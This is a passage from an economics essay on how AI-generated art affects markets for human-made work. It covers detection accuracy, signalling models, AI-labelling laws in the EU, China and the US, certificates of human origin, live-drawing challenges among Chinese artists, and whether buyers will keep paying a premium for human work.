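Better detection can reduce the platform's profit for a similar reason. The platform earns a share of revenue and doesn't bear the creators' costs, so it profits most from content that viewers value highly. Suppose there is no duty to disclose, AI work has quality 2.5 and the other numbers stay the same. At 60% accuracy every creator uses AI, and revenue averages 1.75 per work. At 90% accuracy about 27% of creators go back to working by hand, and average revenue falls to 1.50. Viewers now discount most of the AI works, which they would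 have enjoyed more without knowing their origin, and the human works that replace the others are less popular than undetected AI works. If AI work is only as good as human work, the same improvement in detection raises average revenue slightly, from 0.983 to 0.989.

Requiring disclosure also reduces creators' total profit in the model, because they bear the penalties and viewers' discounts. The platform gains from the requirement only when AI's quality and its cost advantage are both moderate.

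These results depend heavily on how viewers treat unlabeled work. In this model, they take it at full value however much hidden AI there is, and human creators can reverse a false alarm at no cost. In the print market, by assumption, buyers suspect everything. With 100 AI prints on sale, moving from the weak detector to the strong one raises the shop's total sales from about $3,550 to $5,720, because 43 more painters stay. A platform that takes a commission would therefore want good detection if its customers are suspicious, and might prefer weaker detection if they aren't. The British news readers were already closer to suspicious, since nearly half of them took an uncredited real photograph for AI.

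### When polish no longer proves effort

Buyers also judge makers by how much skill a work seems to have required. In Spence's example, education sorted workers because y units of it cost the less productive ones y and the more productive ones only y/2. If an AI tool lowered those costs to 0.5y and 0.4y, both groups would save, but the less productive workers would save more. To deter imitators who stand to gain 1, the more productive workers would then need 2 units of education instead of 1, at a cost of 0.8 instead of 0.5. If the tool cut both groups' costs to 0.4y, no amount of education would distinguish them.

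In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, Vaccari (2026) works out when sellers stop trying to stand out. Suppose clients would pay a known skilled illustrator $100 more than a known weak one, and 70% of illustrators are skilled. If everyone submits the same sort of portfolio, clients will pay each illustrator $70 more than they would pay a known weak one. A skilled illustrator can gain only another $30 by proving her skill, so she won't try if it takes $40 of extra work. Weak illustrators will submit the same sort of portfolio as long as it costs them no more than $70 to produce. The weak ones then use AI and the skilled ones work by hand, and clients can't tell them apart.

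Vaccari also finds intermediate cases, in which some weak sellers imitate the skilled and the rest give up. Even if skilled sellers stand out, everyone may be worse off than before AI, because the extra work needed can outweigh the work the tool saves. Evidence that AI can't easily supply, such as a supervised work trial, helps. Enough of it restores full separation between skilled and weak sellers, but a small increase may not, since AI companies could respond by changing their tools and prices to serve weaker sellers.

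In *AI and the Market for Signals*, Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026) model what happens to workers' own skills when they can buy finished output and submit it as theirs. They assume that early work both shows ability and builds it, and that employers can't tell bought output from the worker's own. When less able workers top up their output with AI, the most able have to submit more to stay ahead, so they may work harder than they did before AI, at least until AI becomes very cheap.

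Skill is likely to suffer more when workers can also sell their output elsewhere. Suppose an illustrator can buy a passable picture for $10 and sell one of her own for $10. She can then adjust the size of her portfolio by buying or selling pictures, so how much she draws depends only on the $10 price, and wanting a fuller portfolio gives her no further reason to practise. Cetemen and Ozdenoren conclude that every worker in this situation puts in too little effort, or at best just enough.

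They also find that employers can still rank workers correctly, even when much of the work is bought. This ranking holds only if each worker who buys happens to choose the amount that matches her ability, because she is indifferent between submitting a little more and a little less. The model also has outcomes in which the least able workers all submit the same amount. Vaccari's result, that polished work may reveal little, seems the safer guide to anonymous markets.

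Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied job applications on Freelancer.com, which gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Letters became better tailored to the job, but the correlation between tailoring and hearing back from the employer fell by 52%. The drop was immediate and was larger among experienced employers. Employers began to rely more on workers' past jobs.

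*Making Talk Cheap* (2025) adds a direct measure of effort, the time workers spent on each application. Before language models, applications that took longer were more convincing. Among those written with the platform's AI tool, the ones that took longer were on average less convincing, though still better than earlier applications that had taken the same time. Art buyers have the same reason as employers to stop treating polish as proof of skill. They have less reason to ignore it altogether, because a buyer may enjoy a picture for itself, whereas a cover letter is only a means of getting work.

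### Buyers who don't care and AI work that is better

If no buyer cares about origin, h is zero and every print sells for $10 whatever the detector finds. Now suppose 1,000 buyers each want one print, but only 200 of them care who made it, and nine in ten prints are AI-made. The weak detector leaves 503 prints unflagged. Most of those go to buyers who will pay no more than $10, so competition between sellers lowers the price of all 503 to $10. The strong detector leaves only 143 unflagged, few enough for the 200 buyers to compete over, and the price stays at $37.40. When few people care about origin, painters need accurate detection even more, because it limits the supply of prints that could pass as human work.

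If buyers can tell human work from AI work, they can choose between them according to taste. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) simulates a market in which the two have separate prices. Buyers with a weak preference for human work move almost entirely to AI, while those with a strong preference stay. The price of human work falls from 2.32 to 2.00, while AI work sells for 1.10. Painters who served the middle of the market lose out even without any deception.

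The same thing happened on the stock-image site that Goldberg and Lam studied, where many sellers who didn't use AI left despite visible labels. Sellers there deal with the platform repeatedly, which gives them a reason to label honestly, and the platform has its own detection tools. So the departure of human makers doesn't by itself show that buyers can't tell what they are buying. Chakrabarty and colleagues' book data suggest that sheer volume is another cause.

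AI work may also be worth more than the basic $10. If buyers value a known AI print at w and a known human one at $50, an unflagged print sells for:

w + (50 − w) × (chance that it is human)

When w is $30, nine in ten prints are AI-made and the weak detector is used, the price is about $33. A painter loses less from being mistaken for AI, but one whose costs are $40 still has to leave the market. When w is $50, detection doesn't affect prices. Above $50, painters gain from being mistaken for AI, and AI sellers want a reliable label. Poor detection therefore hurts human makers only while buyers, considering both quality and origin, value human work more.

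Very good AI need not drive out every human maker. *Is Generative AI an Existential Threat to Human Creatives?* (2024) argues that the two must coexist. It assumes that AI content would be worthless without new human work for models to learn from, so as human makers left, AI would earn less until the two were equally profitable. Wu and colleagues make no such assumption, and human work disappears from their model. A generator trained on decades of existing pictures could stay useful long after people stopped making new ones.

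### Sellers with a name to protect

The print market example assumes that buyers don't know the seller. Suppose they trust one painter and pay her the full $50 for each print, which costs her $30 to paint. She could secretly switch to AI and keep the whole $50 until somebody exposed her, but from then on she could sell only AI prints at $10. If she values each future sale 5% less than the one before, continuing to paint the prints herself is worth $400 in total profit. That is at least as profitable as cheating if the chance of exposure is at least 16% per print. Even the weak detector's hit rate is far higher than that, so reputation seems to solve the problem.

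Reputation does much less to keep sellers honest if false alarms can ruin it too. If buyers abandon the painter after any flag, right or wrong, honesty is worth $236 to her under the weak detector and cheating $273, because an honest painter has a 24% chance of losing her reputation with every print. Under the strong detector, honesty is worth $345 and cheating $242. Reputation therefore keeps sellers honest only if accusations are accurate, or if buyers check them before acting.

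A newcomer has no reputation yet, so she must sell at the pooled price until she builds one. In the market where nine in ten prints are AI-made, that price is $16. If painting costs her $30 a print, she loses $14 on each one. She could avoid this loss by proving from the start that she painted them, provided the proof is much harder for an AI seller to obtain.

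## Labels for AI work and proof of human work

A painter who wants $50 for a print can prove that she painted it, or a government can require AI sellers to label theirs so that hers stands out. An AI label usually lowers the price a seller can charge, so the seller gains if it disappears. A certificate of human origin raises the price, so painters will keep it and AI sellers may forge it. If every AI print were labeled, buyers would know that an unlabeled print was made by a person, but if only some painters have certificates, a print without one could be either human or AI work.

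### How marks work and how they get lost

People can read a visible label, such as a caption or an icon, without any tools. But it is the easiest mark to lose, because anyone can crop the picture or repost it without the caption.

Signed metadata is a record stored in the file alongside the picture. The company that runs the generator writes in the record that AI made the picture, computes a short code from the picture's data, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if someone has changed the picture or the record. But the signature doesn't stop anyone from removing the record. A screenshot copies the picture without the record, and the new file looks like one that never had a record.

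A watermark alters pixels or sound too slightly for people to notice, but in a pattern that a detector can find. Because the pattern is part of the picture, it can survive a screenshot, though heavy editing or an attack may destroy it. A company can also log its outputs and later check whether a file matches one of them. Logging adds nothing to the file that someone could strip out, but it works only if the company keeps the log and lets people search it.

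European law requires marks on AI-generated content to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, no current technique meets all four requirements. To check a picture whose metadata has been stripped, people have had to upload it to each AI company's detector. Companies that signed a voluntary European code have until 2 February 2027 to fix this, either by directing each query to the right detector or by marking the content itself to show which detector to use.

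An AI work that loses its mark looks more like a human one. If nobody marks human prints as AI, marking works like a detector with no false alarms, and its hit rate is the share of AI prints that still carry a mark when buyers see them.

The table applies the earlier price formula to the market where nine in ten prints are AI-made and a print is worth $10, plus $40 if a human made it.

| AI prints still marked | Chance that an unmarked print is human | Price of an unmarked print | Gain from removing a mark |
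|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | $14.0 | $4.0 |
| 50% | 18% | $17.3 | $7.3 |
| 90% | 53% | $31.1 | $21.1 |
| 99% | 92% | $46.7 | $36.7 |

Marking AI prints helps painters, but it also raises the reward for removing a mark, because buyers trust unmarked prints more as other sellers comply. Even when 90% of AI prints keep their marks, nearly half of the unmarked prints are AI-made. The prices are based on buyers knowing how often marks get lost. Buyers who thought every AI print was marked would pay $50 for any unmarked print.

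### What the law requires in December 2026

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide AI generators to mark their output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Generators already on the market by that date had until 2 December to comply. The European Parliament approved the package containing this extension by 423 votes to 57, according to its *AI Act* press release, and the Council adopted it on 29 June, according to Ropes & Gray. The marking duty now covers both old and new generators, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

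Most shoppers will not see these marks. In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission (2026) interprets the duty to inform people as applying when someone chooses to check a file. It encourages platforms to preserve the marks but does not require them to. The guidelines also exempt the meshes behind 3D images, so the marking duty doesn't seem to cover the main product on CGTrader.

People and businesses that use AI professionally have a separate duty to visibly label deepfakes, as well as text on matters of public interest that no person has reviewed. The guidelines use "deepfake" more broadly than ordinary speech does, including realistic scenes that merely could exist. A generated image of a harbour sold as a photograph would probably count, but one with a dragon overhead would not. A painterly image of a harbour is less clear, because its status depends partly on whether its audience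 expects it to be authentic. Evidently artistic works still need a label, but it can appear in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Personal use is exempt, and sellers don't have to label content generated before August 2026.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the voluntary code with the 2027 deadline, offers an optional EU icon and an easier way to show compliance. The Commission says about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. IPTC reports that signatories commit to using both signed metadata and watermarks, and to banning users from stripping the metadata.

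China has required both visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content since 1 September 2025, according to Inside Privacy. Under the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), service providers must put the hidden label in the file's metadata and include a visible one in files that people download or export. China also bans anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label, or supplying tools to do so, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content*. The ban on forgery also protects human makers, since a false "AI" label could lower the price of their work.

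In the United States, New York has the narrowest of these laws. *Senate Bill S8420A* requires advertisers to disclose a "synthetic performer", an AI-generated person, if they know the advertisement contains one. The law took effect on 9 June 2026 and exempts promotions for films, television programmes and other expressive works, according to MSK. The bill sets a penalty of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. An advertiser who expects a label to reduce a large campaign's clicks by a third may consider $1,000 a small expense. In summer 2026, New York was the only state with such a rule, though California was considering a similar one, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors, Real Penalties*.

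The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) applies to generators with more than one million monthly users and took effect on 2 August, according to Morgan Lewis (2026). It requires a hidden mark but lets the user choose whether to add a visible one, so a seller can decline the visible label. The duties cover images, video and audio but not text, and lawmakers were already discussing changes when the law took effect, according to TechInformed. From January 2027, large platforms in California must check for embedded records of origin, according to the bill summary published by CalMatters. If that duty survives any changes, platforms will read marks that few buyers would look for themselves.

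### Filters and LinkedIn's slop button

Some platforms let users choose how much AI content they see. Fast Company Middle East describes a setting that does this with a sliding scale. The newsletter platform Substack lets readers scan a post for an estimate of how much of it AI wrote. Both tools depend on identifying AI work, so a buyer who filters out AI still gets human work mixed with whatever AI work the filter missed.

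LinkedIn instead asks its members to flag posts, using a "seems like AI slop" button it added in July 2026. Clicking the button hides the post and helps train the platform's own systems, according to The Next Web's *LinkedIn now has a 'Seems like AI slop' button*. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button* that more than one million people clicked it in the first two weeks. LinkedIn also said that posts it classed as slop were getting 40% fewer views than a few weeks earlier. The button may not explain the whole drop, because LinkedIn had begun a wider crackdown on generic AI posts in May. LinkedIn also decides which posts count as slop, so a change in its classification could change the figure.

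Flags from LinkedIn's "AI slop" button reflect how machine-made a post looks and how much it annoys people, so they are a poor guide to who wrote it. LinkedIn defines slop as content that looks polished but lacks substance, and says it isn't targeting people who use AI to improve their wording, according to ContentGrip's *LinkedIn says 1M users flagged "AI slop" posts in two weeks*. An empty post can therefore lose its audience even if a person wrote it, while a useful AI post keeps one. That may suit readers, but it does little to help writers prove they wrote something themselves.

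### When a certificate is worth believing

McGurk and Khachaturov adapt Spence's model of education to certificates of human origin. Let π be the premium that buyers pay for a credible certificate, c_H an honest maker's cost of proving human origin, and c_A an AI seller's expected cost of claiming it falsely. The certificate separates the two kinds of seller when:

c_A > π > c_H

If the premium π were below c_H, the cost of certification for honest makers, they wouldn't get the certificate. If it were above c_A, the cost for AI sellers, they would get one too. Suppose checks catch a cheat with probability q, and a cheat who gets caught loses L in refunds, fines and future sales. To deter cheating, the premium must be less than the expected loss, q × L, so q must be greater than π/L. With a premium of $40 and a loss of $400, checks must catch more than one cheat in ten. If the premium rises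 to $120, they must catch more than three in ten.

McGurk and Khachaturov expect the spread of AI to raise the premium while better imitations make cheating easier, so a certificate that works today could fail later even if its rules stay the same. They also argue that the condition is partly met automatically, because certifying an AI work as human makes the certificate false. This offers little protection in practice, since a false certificate sells as well as a true one until somebody checks.

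Harsher penalties can substitute for better checks only up to a point, because checks also fail honest makers. If a check wrongly fails an honest maker with probability f, her expected cost is c_H + f × L, which must still be less than π. Take a premium of $40 and $5 for the paperwork. The penalty then has to fall within a range that depends on how accurate the checks are:

| Who checks the work | Smallest loss that deters cheats | Largest loss honest makers will risk |
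|---|---|---|
| Viewers as accurate as Runway's (56.1% hits, 42.0% false alarms) | $71 | $83 |
| Viewers as accurate as those in DF26 (52.6% and 24.0%) | $76 | $146 |
| A strong detector (95% and 2%) | $42 | $1,750 |

When checkers do little better than guess, almost any penalty is either too light to deter cheats or too heavy for honest makers. The cost of proving that work is human-made can also exclude small sellers. A $200 annual fee adds $2 per print for a painter who sells 100 prints a year and $50 per print for one who sells four.

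Mihuashi, a Chinese platform where people commission illustrations, certifies artists who pass its review. Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026), in *But Can You Draw It Live?*, interviewed 17 people from a community that uses it to commission anime-style characters. One of them said that the platform reviews a finished picture and a few images of the work in progress, but not the whole drawing process. The certificate therefore shows that an artist once supplied convincing samples, but is weak evidence of how she made a later commission. Interviewees had seen suspected AI work by certified artists and in the platform's featured rankings, which suggests that q is low. Artists who get caught can lose their certificate, but one interviewee doubted that account bans would stop a cheat, since he could keep opening new accounts.

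Signed records can also support a claim of human origin. From 2028, makers of new cameras sold in California must let users add a hidden record to their files. Such a record can show which device took a picture and when, but photographing an AI picture on a screen would also produce a valid record. McGurk and Khachaturov note that records of edits and AI use don't establish what a person contributed.

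### Drawing live to settle an accusation

The community that Shen and colleagues studied has its own way of testing a suspected artist, called an "AI duidu", or drawing bet. Artists used to answer accusations with layer files and recordings of their work, but people stopped trusting these once AI could fake them. A duidu tests the artist instead of the disputed picture. It has four stages:

1. Somebody publicly accuses an artist, often pointing to details such as a braided chain that breaks off partway. Either side may propose the bet, and accused artists do so surprisingly often.
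2. The two sides agree on rules and stakes, commonly two to three times the artist's commission price. A third person holds the money.
3. The artist draws a new picture on a livestream. The accuser often chooses a subject close to the disputed picture and reveals it only once the stream has begun, which leaves no time to prepare an AI version. A second camera may film the artist's hands and desk. Two hours is now normal, although some streams have run overnight.
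4. Artists and experienced commissioners compare the new drawing with the disputed one and vote on whether the artist used AI for the original. The person holding the money then pays the winner.

The votes can be lopsided. In one case, 157 of 202 voters decided that the artist had used AI, and in another, 252 of 287 did.

A live drawing test shows whether an artist can draw at the level of the disputed picture, in a similar style and under pressure. If her ability falls far short, that is strong evidence that she didn't draw it, and one interviewee thought ten minutes of sketching could be enough in obvious cases. However, a skilled artist who used AI only to save time can pass, as can a hired stand-in or somebody copying a reference off camera. Honest artists can also fail. One drew for four hours after a full day's work while viewers mocked her, and others avoided ordinary corrections because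 redrawing a line might look suspicious.

Nobody knows how often the voters are right. The interviewees said they had been involved in these bets 20 times. The accuser won in ten cases, eight were cancelled, and two were unfinished, so no artist had won. One intermediary said that artists whose work shows no obvious problems rarely get challenged. That is plausible, but the results would be the same if voters had made up their minds after reading the accusation. Only three of the 17 interviewees were accused artists, so the study may also have missed cases that ended well for them.

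For an honest artist, financial loss may be the smallest harm. People often treat a refusal to take part as an admission of guilt, although one accuser pointed out that many artists are socially anxious. One stream limited toilet breaks to five minutes. Another artist reported online abuse to the police, who opened a case, and the intermediary in her bet disappeared with the money. Artists who are cleared have few ways to repair their reputations. Most interviewees still valued the practice, mainly as a deterrent.

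The stakes alone are a weak deterrent. Suppose an artist secretly uses AI for a commission, and her client would have paid nothing had they known, so her premium is the whole price. A stake of three times the price deters her only if the chance that somebody challenges her and wins is above one in three for each commission, and she can avoid losing the stake by refusing to bet. Blacklisting and lost commissions probably provide most of the deterrence, which fits the interviewees' view that the money was secondary.

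### Where AI-assisted work falls

Labels and certificates both need a rule for AI-assisted work. The European Commission's guidelines exempt "standard editing" and other minor changes from marking, such as correcting grammar, removing dust spots, adjusting colours slightly and colourising a black-and-white picture. Replacing a face requires a mark, as does adding or removing an object in a way that changes a picture's meaning. For example, removing a wrecked ship from a news photograph would require a mark, but removing a lamppost from a harbour scene probably would not. Apart from these exempt edits, content that mixes human and generated material counts as synthetic, however much of it a person made.

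A label that doesn't show how much AI contributed can encourage artists to use AI for everything or not at all. McGurk and Khachaturov cite auction evidence from Mandel and Imas that even minimal AI involvement greatly lowers what people will pay for art. Suppose any AI label lowers the price of a painter's print by $20, and having AI do all the work would save her $30. If she uses AI for a tenth of the work and discloses it, she saves $3 and loses $20. If she uses it for everything, she saves $30 and loses the same $20. She therefore has reason to avoid AI, use it for the whole job or hide a small amount of help, but not to disclose a small amount.

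McGurk and Khachaturov would instead record each person's role, including who made the final decisions and which stages were synthetic. A painter who used AI to generate only a cloud could then claim credit for the rest. But every extra claim needs checking, and recording each brushstroke would amount to surveillance, so they prefer limited statements about particular parts of the work. These protect artists' privacy but may make cheats harder to catch. If so, buyers could end up paying a smaller premium for certified work.

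A full recording wouldn't settle every dispute, because people disagree about what counts as using AI. Members of the Chinese commission community were divided over using AI for ideas, pose references, tracing and automated brushes, yet voters in a duidu answer only yes or no. Two voters could watch an artist trace an AI-generated pose, agree on everything she did and still vote differently. A "no AI" certificate would have the same problem unless it listed the tools and uses it allowed.

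## Whether the premium for human-made work lasts as generators improve

Proof of human origin is worth paying for only while buyers will pay more for human work. They do so for several reasons, and better generators weaken some more than others.

### The parts of the premium

Suppose a painter's harbour print sells for $48 more than an AI-generated one. Her print is better drawn, and buyers would pay $20 for that difference whoever made it. They pay another $10 to avoid the hidden faults they suspect in a print that looks machine-made. The remaining $18 is for human origin itself. Buyers would pay $20 extra if they were certain a person had made the print, but they are only 90% confident in the painter's claim that she did.

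premium = quality gap + quality inference + taste × confidence

Suppose generators improve until AI prints are as good as paintings and no longer look machine-made. Anyone could then pass off an AI print as a painting, so a buyer's confidence that a work is human-made might drop to 30%. Reliable proof of its origin could raise that confidence to 95%.

| Situation | Quality gap | Quality inference | Taste × confidence | Premium |
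|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $20 | $10 | $20 × 0.9 = $18 | $48 |
| Equal quality, origin can't be checked | $0 | $0 | $20 × 0.3 = $6 | $6 |
| Equal quality, origin proved | $0 | $0 | $20 × 0.95 = $19 | $19 |

The premium falls from $48 to $6 even though buyers like human art as much as ever. Proof of human authorship restores $13, so a certificate isn't worth having if it costs the painter more than that per print. No certificate can restore the $30 that came from better drawing and fewer suspected faults.

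The formula treats the parts as independent, which they may not be. Chen and colleagues found that people tend to credit pictures they love to human artists, so more likeable AI pictures may also be mistaken for human work more often. Even among the readers most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite, compared with 60% of those who liked AI art most. In every opinion group, between 33.5% and 40.8% of readers chose an AI-made favourite and believed that a person had made it. In a shop without reliable labels, some buyers who prefer human-made work could therefore pay AI sellers more.

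### Status value

Some buyers may also want human work for its status value, because other people can't have it. That value could grow as human work becomes rarer. Alex Imas and Kristóf Madarász found that people will pay at least 50% more for goods that others want but can't get, according to Chicago Booth. Velikov's *What Will Be Scarce?* summarises Imas's further argument that this desire never runs out, because it depends on comparison with other people. In an art experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, AI involvement eliminated the extra value of exclusivity. If that holds generally, someone selling AI art can't create status value simply by limiting an edition to ten prints.

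If status added $15 to the value buyers place on human origin, the premium for work with proof of that origin would rise from $19 to about $33. Without proof, the premium would rise only from $6 to $10.50, because buyers can't show off a human origin they doubt themselves.

McGurk and Khachaturov predict that verified human work will become a status good. They distinguish an ordinary premium from a Veblen effect, in which a higher price itself attracts buyers, and acknowledge that nobody has yet systematically documented one for human-made work. They expect demand to come mainly from wealthy buyers and from institutions that need a person to be accountable. Such a market could pay a few artists very well but support far fewer than illustration does now.

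### Whether human work is still better

The 20-ad test by Ipsos and Syracuse University measures the quality gap fairly directly, because the human-made ads did better even though few viewers spotted the AI ones. For example, 55% of viewers found the human-made ads entertaining, compared with 48% for the AI ads. Ipsos reports that 25% of viewers spotted the AI ads, but Syracuse University reports 13%, the same as the share who suspected the human-made ads, which would mean that viewers couldn't tell the two apart. With either figure, most of the gap must come from the ads themselves.

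The AI ads did best with simple products, such as Febreze air freshener and Herbal Essences shampoo. An AI ad for Fiat was meant to be playful and rebellious but was among the least emotionally stirring of the 20. The best ad in the test was a human-made holiday story for the pet shop Chewy. The test had only ten pairs of ads, so one or two exceptional ones could account for much of the average difference.

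The comparison also put AI at a disadvantage, because nobody edited the AI-generated ads. An agency would have rewritten the weak concepts and recut the footage. The gap between human-made ads and ads that skilled people make with AI is probably smaller.

Readers have already preferred AI work in short passages of literary prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked graduates of leading American creative-writing programmes and three AI models to imitate 50 award-winning authors in up to 450 words. Then 28 readers with creative-writing training and 516 college-educated general readers compared the human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The researchers first gave the models the same instructions as the writers, plus examples. They then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of individual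 authors.

| AI version | Readers | AI chosen for style | AI chosen for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | Trained writers | 29% | 27% |
| Prompted only | General readers | 51% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned on the author | Trained writers | 74% | 58% |
| Fine-tuned on the author | General readers | 80% | 70% |

The percentages for prompted AI are converted from the paper's odds ratios. Trained writers strongly preferred human work to prompted AI, but general readers thought the prompted AI was slightly better written. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages. Fine-tuning also removed many of the clichés that had put the trained writers off, which made the passages both better and harder to detect. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, about 0.3% of what the human writers would have charged for a manuscript of that length. The $81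 doesn't cover the work of turning raw output into a publishable novel.

The prose test suited AI, since a model trained on everything an author has written has an advantage in imitating that author, and a 450-word passage can't show whether a plot holds together. On the other hand, the models date from 2024, and newer ones may need less help. The two tests also set different standards for human work, since the ad test used finished campaigns for major brands and the prose test used writers asked to imitate someone else's style.

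If AI work is better than human work, the quality gap turns negative. In the print example, suppose buyers would pay $20 more for the AI picture if they ignored its origin. Proof of human origin adds only $19 to the painter's print, so even buyers with a strong taste for human work would pay $1 more for the AI picture.

CGTrader's chief executive told Rogelberg that buyers prefer human-made 3D models, but added "at least at this point".

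### What surveys show about changing tastes

Several repeated surveys suggest that people like AI content less than they used to. Pew polls Americans about AI in general, and Rogelberg gives its latest result. The marketing agency Billion Dollar Boy asks consumers about posts by online creators, as reported in Hello Partner's *Marketers Are Spending Big on AI Creator Content* (2025) and EMARKETER's *Consumer skepticism of AI in the creator economy is surging*. MarketingProfs reports a survey that compares young consumers' opinions of AI ads with what advertising executives think those opinions are.

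| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Americans more concerned than excited about AI | 38% (2022) | 52% (2026) |
| Consumers who prefer AI creator content to human-made posts | 60% (2023) | 26% (2025) |
| Consumers who see AI as a negative disruptor of the creator economy | 18% (2023) | 32% (2025) |
| Gap between executives' beliefs and young consumers' views | 32 points (2024) | 37 points (2026) |

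None of these surveys measures a taste for human-made pictures. Concern about AI in general includes fears about jobs, and the gap in the advertising survey could have widened because executives became more optimistic. In the latest round, 82% of executives thought young consumers felt positive about AI ads, while 45% of those consumers did. The survey's lead analyst told Beet.TV for *Gen AI Ads* (2026) that she had expected more exposure to improve young people's opinions.

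The reported fall from 60% to 26% is a drop of 34 points, or 57%, but Agility PR describes a 44% drop in preference since 2023. Even if the larger fall is right, people may have disliked the particular AI posts they saw in those two years without any change in their taste for human origin.

The 16 disclosure experiments on creative writing ended in June 2024, so they can't show what happened later. A direct test would offer matched AI and human pictures for sale to similar buyers every year and tell them which were which. Until someone runs one, there is no good evidence that the preference for human-made work is growing or shrinking.

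### Habit, younger buyers and mixed production

Familiarity with AI doesn't always lead to lasting acceptance, though people often get used to a technology they once disliked. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) followed Chinese painters who resisted AI in 2021 and 2022, then adopted it for practical reasons, but were reconsidering it by 2025. AI could also save the painters work, which is a reason to adopt it that buyers don't have. Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* reports that the American public's attitudes to AI have cooled as people have become more familiar with it.

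The youngest adults are now among AI's harshest critics, so the premium may not fade as younger buyers replace older ones. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 66% of people aged 18 to 29 viewed AI advertising negatively, compared with 38% of those aged 45 to 59. Pew found that 2026 was the first year in which most Americans under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, according to EMARKETER's *Gen Z’s AI ad skepticism puts brand authenticity under the microscope*. People slightly older seem less critical. MarketingProfs reports negative views of AI ads among 39% of consumers aged 16 to 27 but only 20% of those aged 28 to 43, and Agility PR says that 40% of people aged 25 to 34 prefer AI creator content. Surveys taken over two or three years can't show whether today's young critics will soften as they get older.

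The mixing of human and AI work is a better reason to expect the premium to fade. If nearly every illustrator uses AI for something, fewer works will be wholly human-made and buyers may stop asking for them. Gallup found that 75% of Americans accept disclosed AI use for brainstorming and early drafts of ads, while 53% accept it for the final text, images or video.

The premium's future depends largely on whether buyers see human origin as a matter of degree. If they do, a painter who used AI for a rough sketch could keep most of her premium. If any AI use spoils a work for buyers, as Mandel and Imas's auction evidence suggests, few works will qualify as human-made. Those few could gain status value from their rarity, but most working illustrators would lose the premium.

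In *Someday we will all be artists*, Imas argues that the premium will last because the human element is central to what people consume when they buy or view art. A better generator can't supply that element. The argument is strongest for portraits, songs and novels with a known author, and it hardly applies to a stock picture of a petrol pump, where the buyer wants only a usable image.

Dennis Zhang, a marketing professor at Washington University in St. Louis, also expects demand to shift towards things that AI is less likely to make. He told Rogelberg that the number of new smartphone apps rose by about 160% after coding agents appeared, while the number with more than ten reviews fell significantly. The fall may reflect a preference for human work, but Zhang says the results aren't causal. He also suggests that inexperienced developers are now making worse apps, in which case the fall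 reflects lower quality. Thousands of new apps may also have competed for the same reviewers.

### Handmade goods

Factories have made cheap, reliable mugs for generations, yet some people still pay more for handmade ones. *The Handmade Effect*, a 2015 paper by Christoph Fuchs, Martin Schreier and Stijn van Osselaer, reports four studies in which people found products more attractive when they were described as handmade. People felt that handmade products symbolically "contain love", which explained part of the effect even after controlling for effort, quality, uniqueness and authenticity. Participants were more inclined to buy handmade gifts for loved ones than for distant acquaintances. They also paid more for handmade gifts when they wanted to express love than when they wanted the best-performing product. According to *Consumers value handmade products* (2015), customers didn't need to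 know who the maker was.

A later experiment found a narrower effect. Participants imagined buying a gift and saw the same mug described as handmade, as machine-made or not at all. According to SheThePeople's *Does 'Made With Love' Really Sell?*, the mug described as handmade seemed to contain more love and drew higher offers, but only from people with a particular mindset.

The premium also depends on the object's purpose. *The Mind in the Object* found that people valued symbolic objects more when they were handmade, but not functional or merely aesthetic ones, and that scarcity didn't explain the difference. A wedding portrait might therefore keep a premium that a background texture would lose. The finding also means that people don't value human origin for status alone.

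These studies are good evidence that a taste for human origin can survive long after machines match people on quality. Schreier told handWERK that firms had recently been emphasizing handmade production again. But this taste didn't protect most people who made things by hand. McGurk and Khachaturov note that factories usually pushed down hand workers' earnings and eventually displaced much of the trade. A potter can charge extra for a mug today partly because very few potters remain.

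The comparison with images fails in some ways. A potter has touched the mug that the buyer holds, whereas a digital picture is a copy of a file. The love effect is also strongest for gifts, and few people give stock images or video ads as gifts. The premium for handmade goods may also have been easier to sustain than one for digital art will be, because a factory mug often looks factory-made, while a generator can copy the irregularities of a human hand in seconds.

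### Laboratory-grown diamonds

Diamonds are a closer match for an AI picture that nobody can distinguish from a painting. *Welcome to the era of the 'very affordable' diamond* (2026) explains that laboratory-grown stones are chemically and visually identical to mined ones but take weeks to make instead of a billion years or more. Laboratory instruments can still tell them apart from traces of how the crystal grew. The market therefore resembles the last row of the print example, with equal quality and reliable proof of origin.

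Natural diamonds still sell at a premium over laboratory-grown ones. In 2026 a one-carat natural diamond sold for an average of $4,661 in shops, compared with $792 for a laboratory-grown one, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Lab-grown diamond prices plunge 96% as global production surges*. The gap has also widened in percentage terms. 94.7 FM The Word reports that engagement rings with laboratory-grown diamonds cost 26.6% less per carat than those with natural diamonds in 2019 and now cost 72.8% less.

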